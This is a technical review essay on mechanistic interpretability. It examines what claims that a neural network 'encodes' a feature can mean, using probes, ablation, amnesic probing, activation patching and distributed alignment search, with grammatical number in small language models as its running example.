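# Can better probes settle which features a neural network encodes?

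## What it means to say that a network encodes a feature

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this noun is plural" or "this text is in French", or the part of the network that represents it. A network learns its features from data, through adjustments to millions or billions of numerical weights, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it represents. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Papers in the field often report that a network "encodes" some feature, but researchers use the phrase for at least five different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

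### A small language model at work

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. After "The key to the cabinet", an English speaker would continue with "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet", with "are". The verb agrees with the subject in grammatical number (singular or plural), regardless of the number of the nearest noun. According to *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of agreement in an older type of language model, the model has to detect the number of the subject and the verb, keep that information while processing other words, and work out which noun belongs to which verb.

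Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how one small model, pythia-1b, does this. Pythia-1b is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which here are simply the five words. For each token it keeps a running list of 2,048 numbers, the residual stream. The stream passes through 16 layers, and each layer adds to it:

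new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part of a layer has eight heads. Each head copies information from one token's stream into another's, and information moves between tokens only through heads. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a table of weights to get 8,192 new numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second table to get back to 2,048 numbers. The 8,192 hidden units in the middle are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token ("cabinet") into a probability for every possible next token.

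An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. If the activation is (2, −1, 4) and the weights are (0.5, 1, 0.25), the reading along that direction is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Pythia-1b usually gets subject-verb agreement right. It assigns a higher probability to the right verb than to the wrong one for both sentences in 94.8% of the pairs that Yao and colleagues used for evaluation. The average gap in log probability is 3.48, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1.

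### Five claims

Suppose someone now says that pythia-1b encodes whether the subject is plural. They could mean any of the following:

1. A probe can predict plurality from the activations.
2. The network stores plurality in a particular form or unit.
3. The network uses plurality to choose the verb.
4. A particular mechanism computes with it.
5. The internal state is about plurality, and not about something that usually goes along with it.

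A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. To probe for grammatical number, for example, they run the network on a few thousand sentences, save the activations at the subject, label each one singular or plural, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that decoding a property from a layer does not show that the layer computes it. Failure is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because a nonlinear probe may decode a property that a linear one misses.

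The second claim concerns the format of the encoding. Yao and colleagues found a neuron in layer 9 (number 5060) that averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that are not nouns. Nine other neurons in their account behave much the same way, responding to "key" roughly as they do to a verb or an adverb and differently only to "keys". In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) similarly conclude that the smaller Pythia-70m marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked, instead of switching between two marks. They used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Changing the "plural" entries affected the verb more than changing the "singular" ones. High probe accuracy would not show whether a model marks only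 plurals or both plurals and singulars, since number is equally predictable either way.

The format can also vary within a network. The attention head that carries grammatical number forward in pythia-1b has 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues found one direction among them that accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. So "single neurons store it" and "a direction stores it" are both partly true of one property in one model, at different points in the network.

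To test the third claim, use, researchers intervene: they change an internal value while the network runs and watch the output. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They trained a linear probe for subject number, removed the direction it had found from the activations, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until they had eight directions b₁ to b₈. An activation h has a reading λ along each one. The intervention replaces h with

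h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

Setting α = 1 makes the eight readings zero, which erases what they carried, and setting α = 2 reverses their signs. BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention. With the intervention applied to every word's activation in layer 8, BERT chose the *wrong* verb 84.6% of the time. If the intervention had only erased the information, BERT would have been guessing, and would have chosen the wrong verb about 50% of the time.

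However, this result used α = 5, which turns each reading into minus four times itself, possibly well outside the range BERT normally produces. Even so, the same edit on words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions, while an edit along eight random directions made a standard measure of prediction error about 53 times worse. The effect also appears in larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers agreement in models of up to 32 billion weights and describes grammatical inversions in generated text after a reflection along a single direction. Hao and Linzen add that their method can show that a model uses a linear encoding but can never show that it doesn't, because the probes may have missed the encoding.

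A model may not use a feature for a task even if changing that feature affects the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a dictionary entry in Pythia-70m that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they set it by hand on the last word of a sentence. But in sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", its natural value depended on whether "woman" was singular or plural, so the model does not rely on it to match a later verb to "dogs". The researchers also found that some of the entries marking number on plural nouns have no effect on the verb.

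The fourth claim names a mechanism, usually a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces a given behaviour. The circuit that Yao and colleagues propose for pythia-1b has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in layer 13 that carries number to the last word, and eight neurons at the last word that adjust the verb. When they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, the gap between the right and wrong verb fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Swapping in the activations from the partner sentence ("keys" for "key") moved the model 83% of the way to the partner's verb. These are high figures for 18 neurons and one head, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is not the whole mechanism, because a head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry number.

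The fifth claim concerns what the state is about. One dictionary entry in Pythia-70m seemed to mark plural nouns, but when Solinsky and Pakhomov tested more nouns, it turned out to favour plurals that refer to people, such as "children". Another marks plurals of animate things. If the plurals in a test set all refer to people, such as "doctors" and "guards", a unit for "plural" and a unit for "several people" respond identically. Distinguishing them requires plurals such as "keys" and "cabinets". Solinsky and Pakhomov also argue that a language model cannot refer to things at all, because it has no body or senses. They define a unit's meaning by its place in the causal chain from prompt to output. Under that definition, the fifth claim is no longer separate from the third and fourth.

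### What counts as a feature

"Feature", like "encodes", has no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues list four things it can denote in this literature: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a component of a circuit. They themselves define a feature geometrically, as a subspace of the network's representation that need not mean anything. Barez and colleagues count a structure in the activations as a feature only if it predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. A structure that marks plural nouns but has no effect on the model's behaviour would meet the first definition but not the second.

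Part of the difficulty is that networks don't divide obviously into parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units. They write that some researchers take the network apart and ask what each piece does, while others start from a human concept and look for the piece that matches it. Researchers who start from a concept have a label before they see any evidence about the network, which makes it easy to claim more than the evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read more strongly than their methods allowed, with "encodes" among the verbs responsible. They caution that such verbs may reflect the field's habits more than real overreach.

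### A published scale of claims

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about features into six levels, and it is the most careful sorting so far. The survey is about superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, but the six levels also apply outside superposition.

| Level | What it requires | Nearest of the five claims |
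|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations | 1 |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature to within a stated error | 1, and part of 2 |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature's direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | 2 |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | none |
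| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | 3, and part of 4 |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that played no part in building it | 4 |

Shi and colleagues say that the numbered levels are commitments to different kinds of evidence, and that a level need not imply the one below it. A feature's values can be readable even when its direction is not unique (L2 without L3), and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation (L4 without L6).

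The pythia-1b circuit illustrates the top level. Yao and colleagues built it from sentences with a prepositional phrase. Swapping its activations works about as well in sentences with relative clauses (80% to 89%) and in 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia (82%), neither of which they used to build it. The figure drops to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so the account passes L6 for many sentences but fails it for this ordinary construction.

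The scale and the five claims don't match in two places. L4 has no counterpart among the five claims because it tests a reconstruction of the whole activation, not a statement about one feature. And no level corresponds to the fifth claim. In the survey's mathematical setting, a feature is a property that someone has already named, such as "mentions a dog", but with a trained network the name is often in doubt.

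### When the evidence fits more than one answer

A quantity is *identifiable* when the permitted observations determine it uniquely, up to a stated class of harmless changes. Suppose a coffee and a cake together cost $7. The price of the coffee is not identifiable from that bill alone, because it could be $4 or $5. With a second bill, $11 for two coffees and a cake, we can work out that the coffee costs $4. Giving that price in cents would be a harmless change. For level L3, the harmless changes are those of "order, sign and scale".

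Two descriptions are *observationally equivalent* when they give the same results for every observation the investigator can make. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. A magnet would distinguish them, but looking at them, weighing them or picking them up would not. Pythia-1b is a less exact example. After 2,000 steps of training, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about grammatical number, but by the end of training, at step 143,000, a head in layer 13 carried most of it. Someone who saw only the model's choice of verb would have had little sign of this change, since the model got 99.0% of pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at step 143,000.

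*Access* is what an investigator may see and change: a model's outputs, output scores, activations, weights, training data, or training process. Descriptions that are equivalent at one level of access can be distinguishable at another.

A dispute over what a network encodes may therefore last for different reasons. The older probes may have been too weak or the interventions too crude, in which case a better tool can end it. The investigator may lack the access needed to tell the rival descriptions apart, in which case a better tool of the same kind will not help. Or the rival descriptions may agree on everything that anyone could observe, which Joshi and colleagues regard as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence, not a failure of method. The question is which of the five claims a better tool can decide.

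## Whether a property can be read out, and how strong a probe may be

The weakest of the five claims is that a probe can predict a property from a network's activations. The test is to train a probe and count its errors. That count depends on the probe as well as the network, which complicates what should be the easiest claim to check. Researchers have argued since the late 2010s about how powerful a probe should be. Each correction they have proposed removes a real source of error, but none establishes which kind of probe is right.

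### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers train a probe on the activations of a network that has already been trained. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns, as Belinkov (2022) explains in *Probing Classifiers*.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. The procedure was as follows:

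1. Take 39,832 sentences in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb".
2. Run ELMo on them and save the activation h of each word.
3. Compute 45 scores, Ah + b, where A is a table of weights with one row per tag and b is a list of offsets. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.
4. Adjust A and b to lower the average of −log p(correct tag).
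5. Check the probe on held-out sentences, stop when it no longer improves there, and report the share of words it tags correctly.

This is a linear probe, because each score is a reading along one direction plus an offset. A stronger probe, an MLP, adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has the same basic design as the feed-forward part of a transformer layer. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units tagged 97.3%.

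### What a strong probe can work out for itself

Suppose a layer stores two bits, a and b, as the activation (a, b), and all four combinations are equally common. Does the layer encode whether a differs from b?

| (a, b) | Does a differ from b? | Linear rule: a + b > 0.5 | Quadratic rule: (a − b)² > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | no | no |
| (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
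| (1, 1) | no | yes (wrong) | no |

The quadratic rule gets all four cases right, but no linear rule gets more than three. To get the two "yes" cases right, a rule of the form w₁a + w₂b + c > 0 needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c must be positive. To get the two "no" cases right as well, it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so the same sum cannot be positive.

The layer is the same in both columns, so the verdict depends on the class of probe. We could object that the quadratic probe did the comparing itself, but the linear probe does some computing too. (The quadratic rule is a convenient guess here, although a network's symmetries can also supply a reason for choosing a polynomial probe.)

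Removing all limits on the probe doesn't help, for a reason that comes from information theory. The entropy H(T) of a property T is the average number of bits needed to state its value, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the activation R. The mutual information between them is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

By the data processing inequality, I(T; φ(R)) ≤ I(T; R) for any function φ. Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, so a later layer as a whole contains no information about the input that an earlier layer lacks. (A single word's activation can gain information, because attention copies it from other words.) An unlimited probe would therefore find every property at least as well in the raw input as in the last layer. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, note that neuroscientists call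 this problem "decoding from the retina", because a strong enough decoder could identify objects from signals in the retina even though the retina does not recognise objects.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's correction measures how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is useless for this control task. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

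selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP could memorise almost any tagging, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

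The trade-off is harder on a more complex task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP got 92.3% right, against 89.0% for a simpler probe, but it scored 93.0% on the random version, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang think that the simpler probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, but selectivity alone cannot show whether the extra 3.3 points came from ELMo or from the MLP.

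A control task rules out only the shortcut that it imitates, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) describes a different shortcut. Given a word's activation in layer 3 of BERT, its probe identified the *next* word 62.3% of the time, compared with about 12% at the input layer. A part-of-speech probe could therefore infer the tag from the neighbouring words, as a tagger trained from scratch would. A control task with random tags that depend only on the word itself doesn't test for this.

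The control task also rests on the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps predict random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task. The tags are assigned at random, but every occurrence of a word gets the same tag, so a probe can use the word's identity, which activations usually carry, to predict it.

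Researchers can design controls for other shortcuts when they know what to look for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

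### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view, that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train. They argue that the natural goal of probing is to estimate I(T; R). A probe q assigns a probability to each label, and its average −log q(T | R), written H_q(T | R), can never fall below H(T | R). So

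I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the truth. On this view, there is no difference between reading out the property and learning the task. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people learn words partly by memorising them.

This argument settles which class of probe to use, but it makes the answer uninteresting. Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activations in BERT, so in principle someone could recover a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion, and say that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about the network.

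They therefore measure a difference, which they call the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here c is a control function that discards the context, for example by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word. For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and a probe on fixed vectors from fastText (a standard set of word vectors) left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context, the largest gain over fastText was 12%, in English.

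In Basque, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.06 bits. A true gain can't be negative, so the probe on BERT must have fallen further short of perfection than the probe on fastText. The estimate therefore still depended on the strength of the probe and the amount of data available to train it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a definition of how *easy* a property is to extract, but they do not supply one. Belinkov adds that Zhu and Rudzicz later found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

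### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how easily a property can be read out. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe p, sending the labels takes −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the bits needed to send it count too. A probe that has memorised thousands of random tags takes many bits to describe.

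Voita and Titov compute the total in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Before training, Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights θ, and β is the distribution after training. The first term grows as β moves away from α. The second is the expected code length of the labels.

With the online code, Alice doesn't send the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block, until every label has been sent. The total code length is short if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples.

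Description length and accuracy differ most clearly at ELMo's input layer, before the network has used any context. An MLP probe got 93.7% of real tags right and 96.3% of random ones. Yet the real tags took 163 kilobits to send with the variational code, and the random tags took 267. With the online code, the figures were 173 and 302. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and depths of probe on this layer. Comparing accuracies gave the wrong result for eight of them, while comparing description lengths gave the right result for all ten. Their training method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, which left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units in the probe for real tags and 214 and 137 in the one for random tags.

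Description length therefore removes most of the arbitrariness in choosing a probe's size, but it still depends on what Alice and Bob agree on in advance, which is either α or a learning procedure. If they agree to use quadratic rules, they can send "a differs from b" in very few bits, but if they agree on linear rules, they can't compress it at all. The two codes can also rank the same models differently. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights, probing both for whether two phrases refer to the same thing. In layer 2, the variational code was shorter for the random copy (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained model (55 against 65).

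### Information that a given reader can use

An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition of information. They choose a set V of allowed predictors and define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

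I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, I_V is the familiar R² of linear regression, multiplied by the variance of Y.

For the two stored bits, let V be the logistic probes, which are the linear probes described above. The best probe in V has zero weights and gives each answer a probability of 1/2, because any weights that reduce the loss on some cases increase it at least as much on the others. The usable information about whether a differs from b is therefore 0 bits, even though the best linear rule gets three of the four cases right. If V also allows the term (a − b)², the usable information is the full 1 bit.

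Now suppose the network's next layer computes and stores (a − b)². The mutual information stays the same, but the information usable by a logistic probe rises from 0 bits to 1. Usable information is therefore not subject to the data processing inequality, and it can capture how later layers make a property available. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain much total information about a property but little usable information if the encoding is very nonlinear.

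This is the clearest account of what the two sides disagree about. Pimentel and colleagues want V to be as large as possible, and Hewitt and Liang want it to be small. Once V is chosen, the question has a definite answer, and Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate it from a finite sample to within a known error if V is not too complex. But the researcher has to choose V, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one choice over another.

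### Comparison with random networks

Probes often do well on untrained networks. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe got 96.3% of tags right from ELMo's word vectors after they had passed through an untrained network, almost the same as from ELMo's second layer. The two-bit example suggests why. If (a, b) passes through a wide layer of neurons with random weights and offsets, a linear probe can almost always detect whether a differs from b by combining the neurons' nonlinear outputs.

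*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make this comparison a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. For a probe, the test is to train it on the real network and on B copies with random weights, and then compute

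p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to three cases:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
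- **Latitude and longitude of places, in pythia-160m.** The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did better, and by the final layers the difference was clear.

The baseline prevents researchers from crediting training with something that was already in the input or that random mixing provides, but it doesn't show that a layer lacks the property. As the paper points out, BERT's other layers contain information about parts of speech, much of which comes from the word vectors and remains after passing through a random network.

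Scoring higher on a trained network than on a random one is not conclusive either. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a probe may do so because the trained network preserves the neighbouring words better, not because it represents syntax. The test also needs a probe of limited strength. A random network will usually give different sentences different activations too, so a perfect probe would do equally well on both networks.

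### Predicting activations from features

All of these methods predict a property from activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, go in the other direction, an approach long used in neuroscience. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from a list of features. It reports the share of variance left unexplained:

UV = 1 − R²

A feature's contribution is the increase in UV after removing that feature and refitting the probe. Unlike accuracy, this measure puts different features on a common scale. It also measures what a feature adds beyond others that are correlated with it.

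They tested it on wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to predicting the activations. So the probe's higher accuracy for speakers does not show that the model mainly represents speakers. In a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers, the top layers represented almost nothing except the speaker, although an ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds there. In BERT, syntactic features improved the prediction even when the regression already had a vector for each word. So the success of syntax probes is not just a by-product of word identity, though the regression's features did not include the neighbouring words that Kunz and Kuhlmann worry about.

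The results depend on how the researcher describes each feature. When Shen and colleagues cut their word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution of word identity fell to 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. They advise caution in ranking features against each other, and are more confident comparing the same feature across models.

The strength of an encoding probe can also change whether a feature appears to contribute. Suppose a layer stores three numbers, a, b and (a − b)², and the features on the list are a, b and "a differs from b". With a linear encoding probe, removing the last feature raises UV from 0 to 1/3, because no linear combination of a and b predicts the third number. With a quadratic probe, removing it leaves UV at 0, so the feature appears to contribute nothing even though the layer stores it outright.

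### Which class of probe to choose

Researchers still disagree about how strong a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some want minimal probes, so that any success is due to the representation, while others want the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation.

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe should depend on the purpose of the study. If the aim is only to find out whether a property can be predicted, there is no reason to limit the probe. If the aim is to find out whether the network stores the property in a simple form, the probe should match the hypothesized form, so a linear probe tests for a linear form. This seems right, but it means that two studies with different aims can reach opposite conclusions about the same layer without either being mistaken.

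A linear probe can miss a property that the network could compute in its very next step. Linear probes are often defended as imitating what the next layer can read, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear. For example, a feed-forward layer needs only two ReLU neurons to compute whether bit a differs from bit b, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A linear probe would miss this property. An MLP probe as wide as the network's own layers would detect it, but a probe that wide could also memorise its labels. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons per layer, and Hewitt and Liang's probe could memorise most random tags with 1,000. Even a probe that matched the next layer exactly would show only what that layer could compute, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that some of what probes find has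 little effect on a model's output.

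## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that it has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision, and others on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.79% of the time after past-tense training and 82.93% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

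Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started the same type of network from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 61.4%, still better than guessing. So a probe's accuracy cannot show whether a network uses tense, and researchers have to intervene on the network to find out.

### Switching units off

The oldest way to do this is ablation, which means disabling part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared ablation with probing in four image-recognition networks. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups based on how much more a unit responds to one class of image, such as bookcases, than to other classes, and how strongly it responds overall. They trained a probe on each group, then ablated each group and counted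 how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of possible answers.

Probes did best on the most selective groups, including units that respond much less to the class than to other images. Yet ablating most of these groups did little harm. Ablation caused large drops mainly when the units were both highly selective and highly active. In one layer of the network AlexNet, ablating that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places.

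A drop like this shows that the network depends on those units for bookcases, but it doesn't show what they contribute, since one unit may encode several properties. Zero may also be an unusual value for a unit, and researchers who use an average instead can reach different conclusions about circuits.

### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to remove a property instead of a unit. In its usual form, the procedure is as follows:

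1. Train a linear probe for the property, and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Replace each activation h with h − (w·h)w, which makes the reading along w zero.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations, and measure how much worse it does its own task.

Hao and Linzen found their eight directions for grammatical number in the same way, but reversed the readings instead of erasing them.

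A drop in step 4 is evidence that the network uses the property only if the edit removed that property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe is likely to rely on other features too, even when the property's features alone would give perfect accuracy. The edit can then leave some of the property in place, and in the worst case it destroys everything the network needs for its task.

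Both failures can happen at once. Suppose an activation is (c, s), where c is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and s is 1 for subjects that refer to people and −1 for all others. In the training sentences, all the plurals refer to people and all the singulars to things, so the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The direction that separates them by the widest margin is the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. Projecting it out turns both activations into (0, 0), which erases the information about people along with the information about number. But the activation for "keys" is (1, −1), which has no component along the diagonal, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

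Better removal methods solve part of the problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) finds that the repeated projections make random changes to the activations, and that two newer methods are more targeted. Mean projection removes only the direction that joins the averages of the two classes. LEACE makes the smallest edit that stops every linear probe from doing better than guessing. Neither would help in the example, because the averages of the two classes also differ along the diagonal. More varied sentences, such as some about keys, would fix that.

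### Copying a state from another input

Activation patching replaces one of a network's activations with the one it produced for a different input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries something that matters for recalling the location.

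The two landmarks also differ in age, country and height, and the patch copies all of this at once. Researchers can narrow it down by choosing inputs that differ in only one property, or by patching only one direction v. If the saved activation has a reading of p_A along v, and the activation h_B of the current input has a reading of p_B, then the patched activation is

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

and everything at right angles to v stays the same. A patch that changes nothing is weak evidence, because, as Makelov and colleagues note, backup components can become active when another component changes.

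An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the researcher predicts from a proposed algorithm. The researcher matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network and works out what the algorithm would answer if one variable took its value from another input. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches after which the network gives the predicted answer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested a small network that receives four objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and then checks whether the results agree. Here is one swap, where the base is the current input and the source is the other input:

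| | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, B) | yes | yes | true |
| Source (C, D, E, F) | no | no | true |
| Base, with the first comparison from the source | no | yes | false |

If the network stores the first comparison at the chosen place, swapping that part should change its answer to "false". This test is demanding because the answer to both inputs is "true", so the network could not pass by copying the source's answer.

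### Learning which direction to swap

The difficulty is finding the right place. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons that receives two bits and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ > 1.8. Suppose we guess that H₁ stores the first bit. Copying H₁ from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1) should then produce "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network says "false". Rotating the pair (H₁, H₂) back by 20° gives exactly (x₁, x₂), and swapping the first of these numbers works every time. The network does store the first bit, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

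Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Freeze the network, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with an adjustable rotation R.
3. Copy the first k numbers of the rotated source into the rotated base, undo the rotation and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and repeat over many swaps.

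In the first hidden layer of the equality network, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% in the best of three runs, scored on the training swaps. Guessing would score about 50%, and the best match from an exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached 60%. For a proposed algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, DAS reached at most 55%, so it did not make every algorithm fit.

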